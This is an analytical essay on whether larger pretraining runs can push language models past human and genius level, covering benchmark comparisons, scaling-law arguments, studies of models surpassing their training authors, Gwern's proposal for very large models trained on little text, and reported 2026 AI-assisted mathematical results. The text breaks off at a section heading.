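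GPT-4.5 disappointed many early users, who found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2025) wrote in the model's system card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. The evaluator METR put GPT-4.5's time horizon at about 30 minutes.

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and o1 2.28. One unit is about 24 points on Epoch's index, so GPT-4.5 was about 12 points above GPT-4 and 8 above GPT-4o. OpenAI probably built o1 on a base model similar to GPT-4o's. If so, reasoning training and longer thinking added about 12 points to that base, compared with the 8 that roughly ten times the pretraining compute would have added.

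Even the 8 points overstate the effect of size. In its announcement, OpenAI credits improvements in architecture and optimization, and new training techniques that used data from smaller models, although it also says that it got its results "purely" by scaling. OpenAI then matched GPT-4.5 less than two months later with GPT-4.1, a smaller and cheaper replacement. GPT-4.1 scores 137.5 on Epoch's index, and GPT-4.5 would score about 137 by the conversion above.

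### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test in one respect, because Anthropic gave reasoning training to both Mythos and the company's smaller models. The Mythos system card compares the model with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 92.8% |
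| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 39.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.4% | 82% | 75.1% |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% |

Opus 4.6 had little room to improve on GPQA, but Mythos was far ahead of it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on SWE-bench Pro. The biggest gain was in mathematical proofs, but it is the least useful evidence about the effect of size. GPT-5.4 did almost as well as Mythos on the proofs but not on the exam or SWE-bench Pro, so good training for proofs may be enough to explain the gain.

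Anthropic also tracks its models on its own version of the index. In the period leading to Mythos Preview, they improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. The company checked whether AI assistance had caused the speedup and concluded that human research had, but it won't describe that research publicly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a new method instead of a larger model. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the model's architecture or training methods either.

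Soon after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a smaller model, Opus 4.7, in April 2026. By the company's own measure, Opus 4.7 was only about a point above the old trend. Opus 4.8, also smaller and released in May, did not surpass Mythos Preview either, according to Anthropic (2026). If a new method had produced the whole jump, Anthropic could presumably have used it on Opus as well. Size is therefore a likely cause of at least part of the gain, unless the method works only on larger models or takes longer to apply.

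The full release came in June. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, so Fable's score can represent both. Epoch AI scores Fable 5 at 161.0 and Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, at 158.3. Nesov thinks Mythos 5 took no more than about four times the pretraining compute of Opus. If it took four times as much, the 2.7-point difference would equal about 4.5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

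OpenAI got almost the same gain without announcing a larger model. GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute on each answer, scores 161.3. Size probably helps more in some fields than it does on the index. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests.

### Have the returns fallen?

Ord made a narrower argument in early 2026, before Mythos. He accepts that the scaling laws may still hold, but argues that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute now brings less practical benefit than it did before GPT-4, perhaps because developers had already used all the books and could add only worse text. He estimates that pretraining's contribution to AI progress has roughly halved.

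His evidence is that OpenAI tried a much larger model and soon withdrew it, and that xAI scaled the most without producing the best model. Epoch's figures support the point about xAI. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOPs and scores 147.1. GPT-5 came out a month later and scores 150.0 with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released the same month as Grok 4, scores 145.0 with about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

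These comparisons show that compute doesn't determine which company has the best model, but they are poor measures of what compute adds because the companies used different data and methods. Part of Grok 4's total compute went to reinforcement learning. Qwen may also score better on the index than it performs in use, since Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models train harder for the tests.

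Nesov attributes the slump to a shortage of hardware for serving large models, and thinks developers used better pretraining in 2023 and 2024 mainly to cut costs. He considers Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, the first models since GPT-4 to gain ability from more pretraining. Ord doesn't really disagree, since he attributes the slump partly to the cost of serving large models. With Mythos, the largest Claude model was again clearly ahead of the others, which suggests that the slump was at least partly temporary, though OpenAI could match Mythos by spending more on each answer.

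The timing of recent progress supports Ord's view. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. This coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. By Epoch's speculative estimate, GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, goes further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining error, and that recent progress has come mostly from techniques that need little training compute, such as instruction tuning, distillation and step-by-step reasoning. She had already questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay on laws that regulate models by their compute.

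Her main examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. She found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models, according to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

But pretraining compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,900 per parameter, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, or 19 per parameter. Falcon therefore took only about five times the compute, though it has 22 times as many parameters. BLOOM's developers used about two tokens per parameter, far too few for a model of its size. Hooker's examples are good evidence that better data and methods can make up for a fivefold difference in compute, but they don't show what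 would happen if a developer trained Llama 3 8B's successor with ten times the compute and the same methods.

### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

The forecasts of effective compute assume that better methods multiply the value of each FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and that larger training runs had probably contributed somewhat more to progress than better methods had.

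Dividing the credit this way works only if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Suppose error falls as compute to the power 0.05 with an old method and 0.06 with a new one, and the two are equally good in small experiments. After compute grows a millionfold, the old method would need 16 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error. After another millionfold increase, it would need 250 times as much. The new method's advantage grows because it is used at a larger scale, even though nobody has improved it.

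*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformers that language models use today, and the switch from Kaplan's balance of size and data to Chinchilla's. The estimated total gain depends heavily on how much faster transformers improve with scale than LSTMs do. When the researchers changed that difference by 25% in either direction and kept the rest of the formula fixed, their estimate ranged from 17 times to more than 2 million times.

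If that view is right, researchers usually get credit for gains that required larger training runs. Scaling would then have mattered more than Hooker thinks, and a slowdown in compute after 2028 would also slow measured progress in methods. An even larger model might not gain as much, because developers have already replaced LSTMs and adopted Chinchilla's balance, and future gains depend on whether they find similar improvements.

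Nesov doubts that annual gains in efficiency can be multiplied together over many years. Better text filtering, for example, helps less once a model needs all the text it can get. He points to a comparison in which several years of improvements to the dense transformer reduced the compute needed by about fivefold in total, far less than gains of three- or fourfold a year would produce. Another forecaster replied that the best-known advances have kept working at larger scales, which is certainly true of transformers. Both may be right, since a few large advances can keep working at larger scales even if many small ones stop helping.

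Hooker's techniques are mostly outside this dispute. Reasoning training barely affects a model's error on ordinary text, so studies that measure progress by that error miss most of the training's value.

### Nesov's comparison for 2028 and 2031

Nesov expects the 2028 model to use about 15 times the pretraining compute of Mythos 5. Higher sparsity should double that to 30 times the effective compute. But the 2028 model, unlike Mythos 5, will have too little data, so he lowers the estimate to perhaps 20 times, though the size of that reduction is a guess.

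To picture the 2028 model, he compares Mythos 5 with a model as far below it as the 2028 model would be above it. That model would have a twentieth of Mythos 5's compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOPs. He thinks this is roughly the level of the base model behind GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably reused for o3 and GPT-5.1, and that GPT-5.1 was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The step from 2026 to 2028 would then be like the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5. The step to 2031 would be about two-thirds as large on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a sevenfold increase in effective compute.

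Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.9 on Epoch's index, 14 points below Fable 5. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 more than eight months before Fable 5, and in between it improved the training it does after pretraining. Nesov asks readers to set those differences aside. Epoch's scores for the models released in between make it possible to roughly separate the effect of larger pretraining from the effect of those improvements.

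| Step | Points | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6 | Five months of other improvements |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 | 2.1 | Size |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | 2.7 | Four months of other improvements |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 2.7 | Size |

On this division, size accounts for about 5 of the 14 points, or a third. If Nesov is right that effective compute differs 20-fold, that is 3.7 points per tenfold increase.

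The estimate is rough. Epoch's margins of error are wider than any of these steps, and Anthropic may have changed the size of Sonnet or Opus between versions. Distillation could also hide part of the effect, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers is better than it would be without them. Few tests are hard enough to separate the best models, so the differences between them could look smaller than they are.

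### What 100 trillion active parameters would add

A model with 100 trillion active parameters would need about 2.7 times the compute of the 2031 model, and its data shortage would be worse. Applying the same discount as in Nesov's 2031 step reduces this to about a 2.3-fold increase in effective compute. Multiplying the three steps (20 × 7.4 × 2.3) gives about 340 times the effective compute of Mythos 5.

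| Step | Gain in effective compute | Points from size alone | Points if Nesov's comparison is taken whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 to 2028 | 20x | 5 | 14 |
| 2028 to 2031 | 7x | 3 | 9 |
| 2031 to 100 trillion active | 2.3x | 1 | 4 |

The totals are about 9 and 27 points. Nine points is about the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, which developers covered in less than ten months. It would make the time horizon about four times as long. Twenty-seven points would make it more than 40 times as long, but most of the extra 18 or so points come from improvements in later training that size alone would not bring.

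The gain from pure scaling should therefore be nearer the lower figure, though it could exceed that figure if reinforcement learning works better on a larger base model, as OpenAI expects. A gain of 10 to 15 points seems plausible over the six to eight years that the compute forecasts allow. At the recent pace of about 13 points a year, other improvements would add much more in that time.

If the constants estimated by Hoffmann and colleagues hold, 340 times the effective compute would lower prediction error only slightly, from about 1.76 to 1.72, but would cut the avoidable part of that error by more than half. Nobody has tested those constants at anything like this scale.

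Knowledge of obscure facts, which improved so much in GPT-4.5, would probably not keep growing in proportion to model size. With 3 quadrillion total parameters and 200 trillion unique tokens of training text, the model would have 15 parameters per unique token. More parameters can help a model remember rare facts in its training data, but they can't supply facts missing from that data.

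## Whether a model trained on human text can surpass its authors

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included, and hardly any of its training text records thinking above the level of the best humans. Some people conclude that scaling alone would bring a model closer to human ability but never past it.

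In one simple setting, this is provably right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, suppose that k experts answer the same questions and that a model learns to copy all of them exactly. The model then gives each expert's answers one time in k, so its expected score R is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

A model that gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do can't beat the best expert, because its performance is an average of theirs. But a setting called temperature lets users change how often the model gives each answer. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

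### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose that in some chess position, players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose among six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these players faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, the same model plays the players' most common choice every time, and this is the best move because their mistakes are split among the other six.

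Zhang and colleagues tested this with about a billion games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models saw only the text of the moves, without the board, rules or ratings. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At higher temperatures, they lost this advantage over the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 never exceeded that rating.

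The gain came mostly from avoiding blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its chance of winning rose by only two percentage points on average, but by more than five in a few positions.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because better players make less varied moves. A player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player is not a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The data fit this explanation: the higher the cap, the less varied the moves, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, averaging helps least where authors are already very good. (Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500 before they have played a game, so even the successful models were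 far from expert level.)

Averaging also can't produce an idea that none of the authors had. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model at low temperature makes the same mistake every time. On an unsolved problem, no author has given the right answer, so it can't be the most popular one. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising."

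### Combining what different people know

A model can also benefit from specialization among its authors. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that people mostly write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer will therefore discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist, but it will also repeat astrologers' claims about astrology.

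Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested whether a model can outperform the experts it learns from, using simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about a fictional world. In one experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another, each expert was a specialist who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough specialists, the model got nearly everything right, as long as they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

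The hardest questions needed facts from two experts. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country the town is in, but neither could name the person's country of birth. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on all the single facts, plus 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. It answered 34% of the two-expert questions, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60%.

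That result favors longer reasoning over larger models. In preliminary runs, Abreu and colleagues found that a bigger model did little better at combining facts. They also cite earlier research in which larger models knew more single facts but failed just as often to combine them. Their experiments didn't test whether a model can discover a skill that no expert has.

How impressive this is depends on what counts as surpassing humans. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best individual over a wide range of questions and beating the best available human answer to each question. A model can do the first by being a competent specialist in everything, which no person is. The second is closer to surpassing genius. Cunningham thinks it would require filling gaps between what different people know, noticing patterns they missed, or using knowledge they have but can't put into words.

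People's unspoken knowledge often lets them recognize good work that they couldn't have produced, and a model can learn from their ratings. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. The result also depends on training after pretraining, so it isn't evidence that scaling alone would be enough. When Cunningham last updated his essay, in April 2024, he still had no clear case of a language model beating every human by spotting a pattern they had missed.

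### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The best-known reply to the ceiling argument is that predicting text is harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for large enough numbers.

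Scientific papers are a more useful example because researchers write down an experiment's result after seeing it, while a model has to predict it from the description of the method. News reports likewise record events that no reporter foresaw. A model that predicted such texts well would have to understand chemistry or politics better than the people who wrote them. Yudkowsky adds that a model can predict someone's mistakes without being prone to them, just as an actress can play a fool without being one.

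The training objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that human brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, so we can't tell from this objective what a learner will become able to do.

For the same reason, though, it doesn't show that a model will surpass humans. Critics of Yudkowsky's post replied that a perfect predictor would have to be brilliant, but no real model will be perfect, and a model's architecture and training determine how close it gets. Nobody expects a larger language model to learn to factor huge numbers just because doing so would lower its error.

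Superhuman insight may also lower a model's training error very little. Suppose that one token in a million depends on an insight that its author lacked, and that a model with the insight would raise the token's probability from 1% to 50%. The average error would fall by ln(50)/1,000,000, or about 0.000004. The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues imply that going from Mythos 5 to a model with 100 trillion active parameters would lower the error by about 0.04, or 10,000 times as much. Nearly all of that improvement could come from predicting ordinary text a little better. A general skill that improves many predictions would lower the error more, but people already have most such skills.

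A model that predicts text better than people also won't necessarily do other work better. The writer Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) that even GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than humans do. It was still far worse than humans at almost everything else.

Even if a model has learned something that the people who wrote its training text didn't know, its answers to questions may not show it. Cunningham imagines a model that has picked up an undiscovered regularity from astronomical records. If someone asks it where Venus will be on June 16, it may answer as a human astronomer would, but if it has to complete the sentence "On June 16 Venus was observed to be", it may use the regularity and give a better answer. Later training might teach the model to use such knowledge in ordinary conversation, but the trainers would need some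 way to recognize answers better than their own.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a different route. A model could learn general reasoning skills from people and then apply them faster and with fewer errors. Its example is IBM's Deep Blue, which considered possible moves as its programmers did, but far more quickly. This seems right, but the example mainly supports using more compute on each answer, because Deep Blue got its advantage by searching through millions of positions.

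### What happens just above human level

A milder version of the ceiling argument accepts that a model could somewhat surpass its authors, but holds that progress would then slow for lack of suitable text. One forecaster illustrates this with IQ. People with an IQ of 160, about one in 30,000, have written very little of the available text, and nobody with an IQ of 1,000 has written any. A model might extrapolate from what it has read to 200 or even 240. To go further, developers would need as much new text as the internet holds, written at the 240 level, and only the models could write it.

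The first internet was nearly free to collect, but the cost of each such step would grow quickly. If a model k times as intelligent needs k times the parameters, it also needs about k times the training text. Each token of that text costs about k times as much, because a larger model has to write it, so the text costs about k² times as much in total. A model 2.4 times as intelligent would need text that costs almost six times as much, not counting any laboratory experiments that the text should report.

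The arithmetic is shaky, since nobody knows how parameters relate to IQ, and a score of 240 does not mean 2.4 times as much intelligence as a score of 100. Money may not be the main obstacle. At $106 per million output tokens, a model with 100 trillion active parameters could write 200 trillion tokens for about $21 billion, less than a fifth of its training cost. Writing 20 tokens for each one kept would raise the cost to about $420 billion, but it would also allow a great deal of checking.

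The harder problem is telling which of the new text is right. For this reason, the forecaster later made an exception for mathematics and some kinds of programming, where a computer can easily check answers, so models could generate good training text well above human level. In most of science, checking an idea requires an experiment and sometimes takes years. Models could therefore surpass the best humans much earlier in mathematics than in medicine, and more through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than through larger pretraining runs.

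### The comparison with the brain

Part of the appeal of 100 trillion parameters as a target comes from a comparison with the human brain that is weak for several reasons. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and learning changes their strength much as training changes a model's parameters. By this comparison, a model with that many parameters should match a person.

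A synapse is a living structure that changes over time, not a parameter, and Gwern notes that many neuroscience results seem to imply it is worth thousands of parameters. But GPT-3 had only about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and it seemed to contain far more than a thousandth of a person's knowledge. By this comparison, either synapses are worth much less than parameters or the brain uses them wastefully.

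It is also unclear whether to compare synapses with active or total parameters. Total parameters are the more natural match, because the brain stores all its synapses but uses only some of them intensively at any moment. By that comparison, Nesov's model for 2028 would already have more than twice as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and a model with 100 trillion active parameters would have 30 times as many.

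They differ most in how much data they learn from. A 12-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. Nesov assumes 200 trillion unique tokens for a frontier model, which is 1.5 million times as many. The child has about 750,000 synapses for each token of language, while the 100-trillion model has 15 parameters per token.

Some researchers reply that children take in an enormous amount of data through their senses, which could bring their total close to a language model's. Gwern finds this unconvincing because most of that data is repetitive. Someone looking at a screen in a quiet room for an hour receives a huge number of bits but learns very little from most of them. People born deaf or blind often have normal reasoning ability, which would be surprising if intelligence depended on the amount of sensory data. Evolution may explain more of the gap, because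 children start with brains suited to learning about objects, space and other people.

Adding parameters to today's models would not close the gap in data efficiency. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a compute-optimal model given unlimited parameters would still need more than a tenth of the original data to reach the same error. Closing a gap of a thousandfold or more would require a different way of learning.

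Even an exact match in size between a model and the brain would be weak evidence that the model could surpass human geniuses. The best mathematicians have about as many synapses as everyone else, and brain size is only weakly correlated with intelligence among people. But the brain can learn to reason from far less text than language models use. This may be partly because it has so many connections for so little data. Gwern's proposal starts from this idea.

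### Very large models trained on very little text

Gwern suggests that language models generalize poorly because they memorize too well. Standard training quickly finds a solution made of memorized facts and statistical shortcuts, which works on most text but fails oddly on unusual problems. A better solution may exist, but once the error is low, nothing in standard training pushes the model toward it.

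The main evidence is an effect called grokking. Researchers train a small network on an arithmetic problem until it has memorized every training example but still fails on new ones. If they keep training with a penalty on large parameters, the network sometimes learns a general method much later and begins to get new examples right. Gwern proposes causing this deliberately by raising and lowering the learning rate many times. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Raising it to a high value pushes the model out of its current solution ("catapulting" it), and lowering it again lets the model settle into a new one.

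The model would need to be far larger than its data seems to justify, with more than 10 trillion parameters and possibly more than 100 trillion. Gwern proposes making it dense, out of worry that a mixture of experts would reduce its effective size. It would train on only about 100 million words, filtered to be as varied as possible. Gwern reaches 100 trillion by assuming that GPT-4 had about 1 trillion parameters and that grokking needs models about 100 times larger than usual. A separate theory about why small changes to an image fool neural networks suggests a similar size.

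Such a run would need surprisingly little compute. One pass over 130 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters takes

6 × (100 × 10^12) × (1.3 × 10^8) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOPs

and a hundred passes take 8 × 10^24, slightly less than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. Latency would limit how far extra chips could shorten the run. Memory is a bigger hurdle. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter during training, the model would fill about 80 of today's GB300 racks. A large developer could afford that now, so Gwern's method could produce a model with 100 trillion active parameters years before the standard approach does.

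It is unclear whether the model would perform well. Gwern rates the idea's certainty as "unlikely" and says that there is essentially no research on training language models above 10 trillion parameters in this way. Sean Goedecke notes that the essay has not attracted much public attention. Some small experiments support the idea, including *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which found a fivefold saving in data. But fivefold is far less than a thousandfold, and the models in those experiments didn't need to pass through a grokking phase. One critic argues that well-chosen regularization lets a model learn general solutions smoothly, without extreme size.

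The idea is also hard to refute. Gwern expects a run to look like a failure for most of its length and to score badly on tests that reward memory, so a disappointing result could always mean the developer stopped too early. He therefore proposes cheaper trials, such as training small models on arithmetic and testing them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, to see whether catapulted models improve faster than ordinary ones.

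If it worked, the model would reason more like a person but store less knowledge than current models. Gwern would then train it further on a large body of text to add knowledge, and prune it to make it cheaper to run. That could be a major advance, but it would come from a new training method, not from scale alone.

### Arguments that scaling is a dead end

In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people read too much into scaling laws, which don't predict when new abilities will appear or whether they will keep appearing. They also expected good training text to run short, doubted that machine-written text could replace it, and noted that companies were under pressure to make models smaller.

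Their point about scaling laws still holds. Their worry about data looks better founded now than it did then, because Nesov projects a tenfold shortfall for 2030. The pressure towards smaller models has lasted less well, since Anthropic has now released a larger one.

Yann LeCun has long argued that predicting one token after another is a dead end because errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

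(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, the formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 37% chance of success and a 20,000-token answer about two chances in a billion. But models that reason for 20,000 tokens do better on hard problems than models that answer at once. The formula fails because a model can notice a mistake and correct it, or try another approach. Early chat models were bad at this, and after an illegal chess move they would often carry on as if it had been legal, which fits LeCun's description well. Reasoning training has since taught models to check their work, so the objection is stronger against pure pretraining than against language models in general.

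LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, so a model needs to learn from video or by acting in the world. Gwern answers that training on robot data has so far done nothing for other tasks, while robots have benefited greatly from models trained on text. That is good evidence that text contains more about the world than LeCun suggests, though perhaps not enough to learn a craft or run a laboratory.

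Other skeptics argue that models still learn slowly after pretraining. An experienced programmer can learn a new language from a textbook and a few weeks of practice. A model has already read far more code than any programmer, yet it may need many times as many examples to master a language that is rare in its training text. If it learned slowly only because it lacked experience, pretraining should have removed the problem. A larger model would have the same difficulty in a new field with few texts and no automatic way to check answers, as is the case at the edge of most sciences.

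## What results from 2025 and 2026 show about expert and genius level

Models passed human specialists some time ago on many tests with short, checkable answers. People with doctorates got about 70% of the GPQA Diamond science questions right when OpenAI tested them in 2024, and Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, gets 93.5%. Research is harder because nobody knows the answers in advance, and in 2025 models still did it at about the level of a competent specialist. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months.

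In 2026, models began to solve problems on which the best mathematicians had been stuck for decades.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026 a model built by OpenAI (2026) proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. That looks tiny, but because it doesn't shrink, the new arrangements eventually beat the grid by any factor you like.

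Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well, but hardly anyone expected them to be useful for a problem about points in a plane.

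The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search for proofs. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which the Fields medalist Tim Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

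Several of them thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, since such proofs usually need new ideas, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

### The local smoothing conjecture

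In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. Mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, using a new auxiliary differential equation. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) gives the fullest account. The result also settles two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before.

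A day later, OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The company contacted outside experts only after that. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

Results like this can take very little prompting. OpenAI released 706 results at once on October 6. According to Dent (2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. The researcher Sophie Huiberts, a critic of the release, cites an OpenAI figure of three hours of model time per result on average (*Community and Company*).

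### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries. OpenAI's models proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, although many researchers had expected it to be 2.

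*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains both halves of the proof. OpenAI released the first half, a method that achieves an exponent of 9/4 over the complex numbers, on October 2. Several mathematicians then proved the same bound themselves or extended it to other number systems. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

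The second half, released on November 24, shows that no method can do better. The model showed that a faster method could be used to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a minimum size that the model had proved separately, which is a contradiction. OpenAI checked the exponent in Lean. The Lean version leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that this doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

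(Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, but the result won't make training cheaper. It describes how costs grow as matrices become arbitrarily large.)

The minimum cost for those networks also answers a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed this until two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*.

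### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude attempted the problem for Anthropic and failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

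On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. A human contributed more to this result than to the other three. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas, one of them new, that already worked in a toy problem, and found the right setting to try them on the real one. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument needed a chain of repeated constructions, and Claude suggested making the chain √X long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that detail alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His timeline begins on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends on November 16.

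The proof exists only as 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker finished in under half an hour.

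People will need much longer to understand the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### Whether this is beyond-genius level

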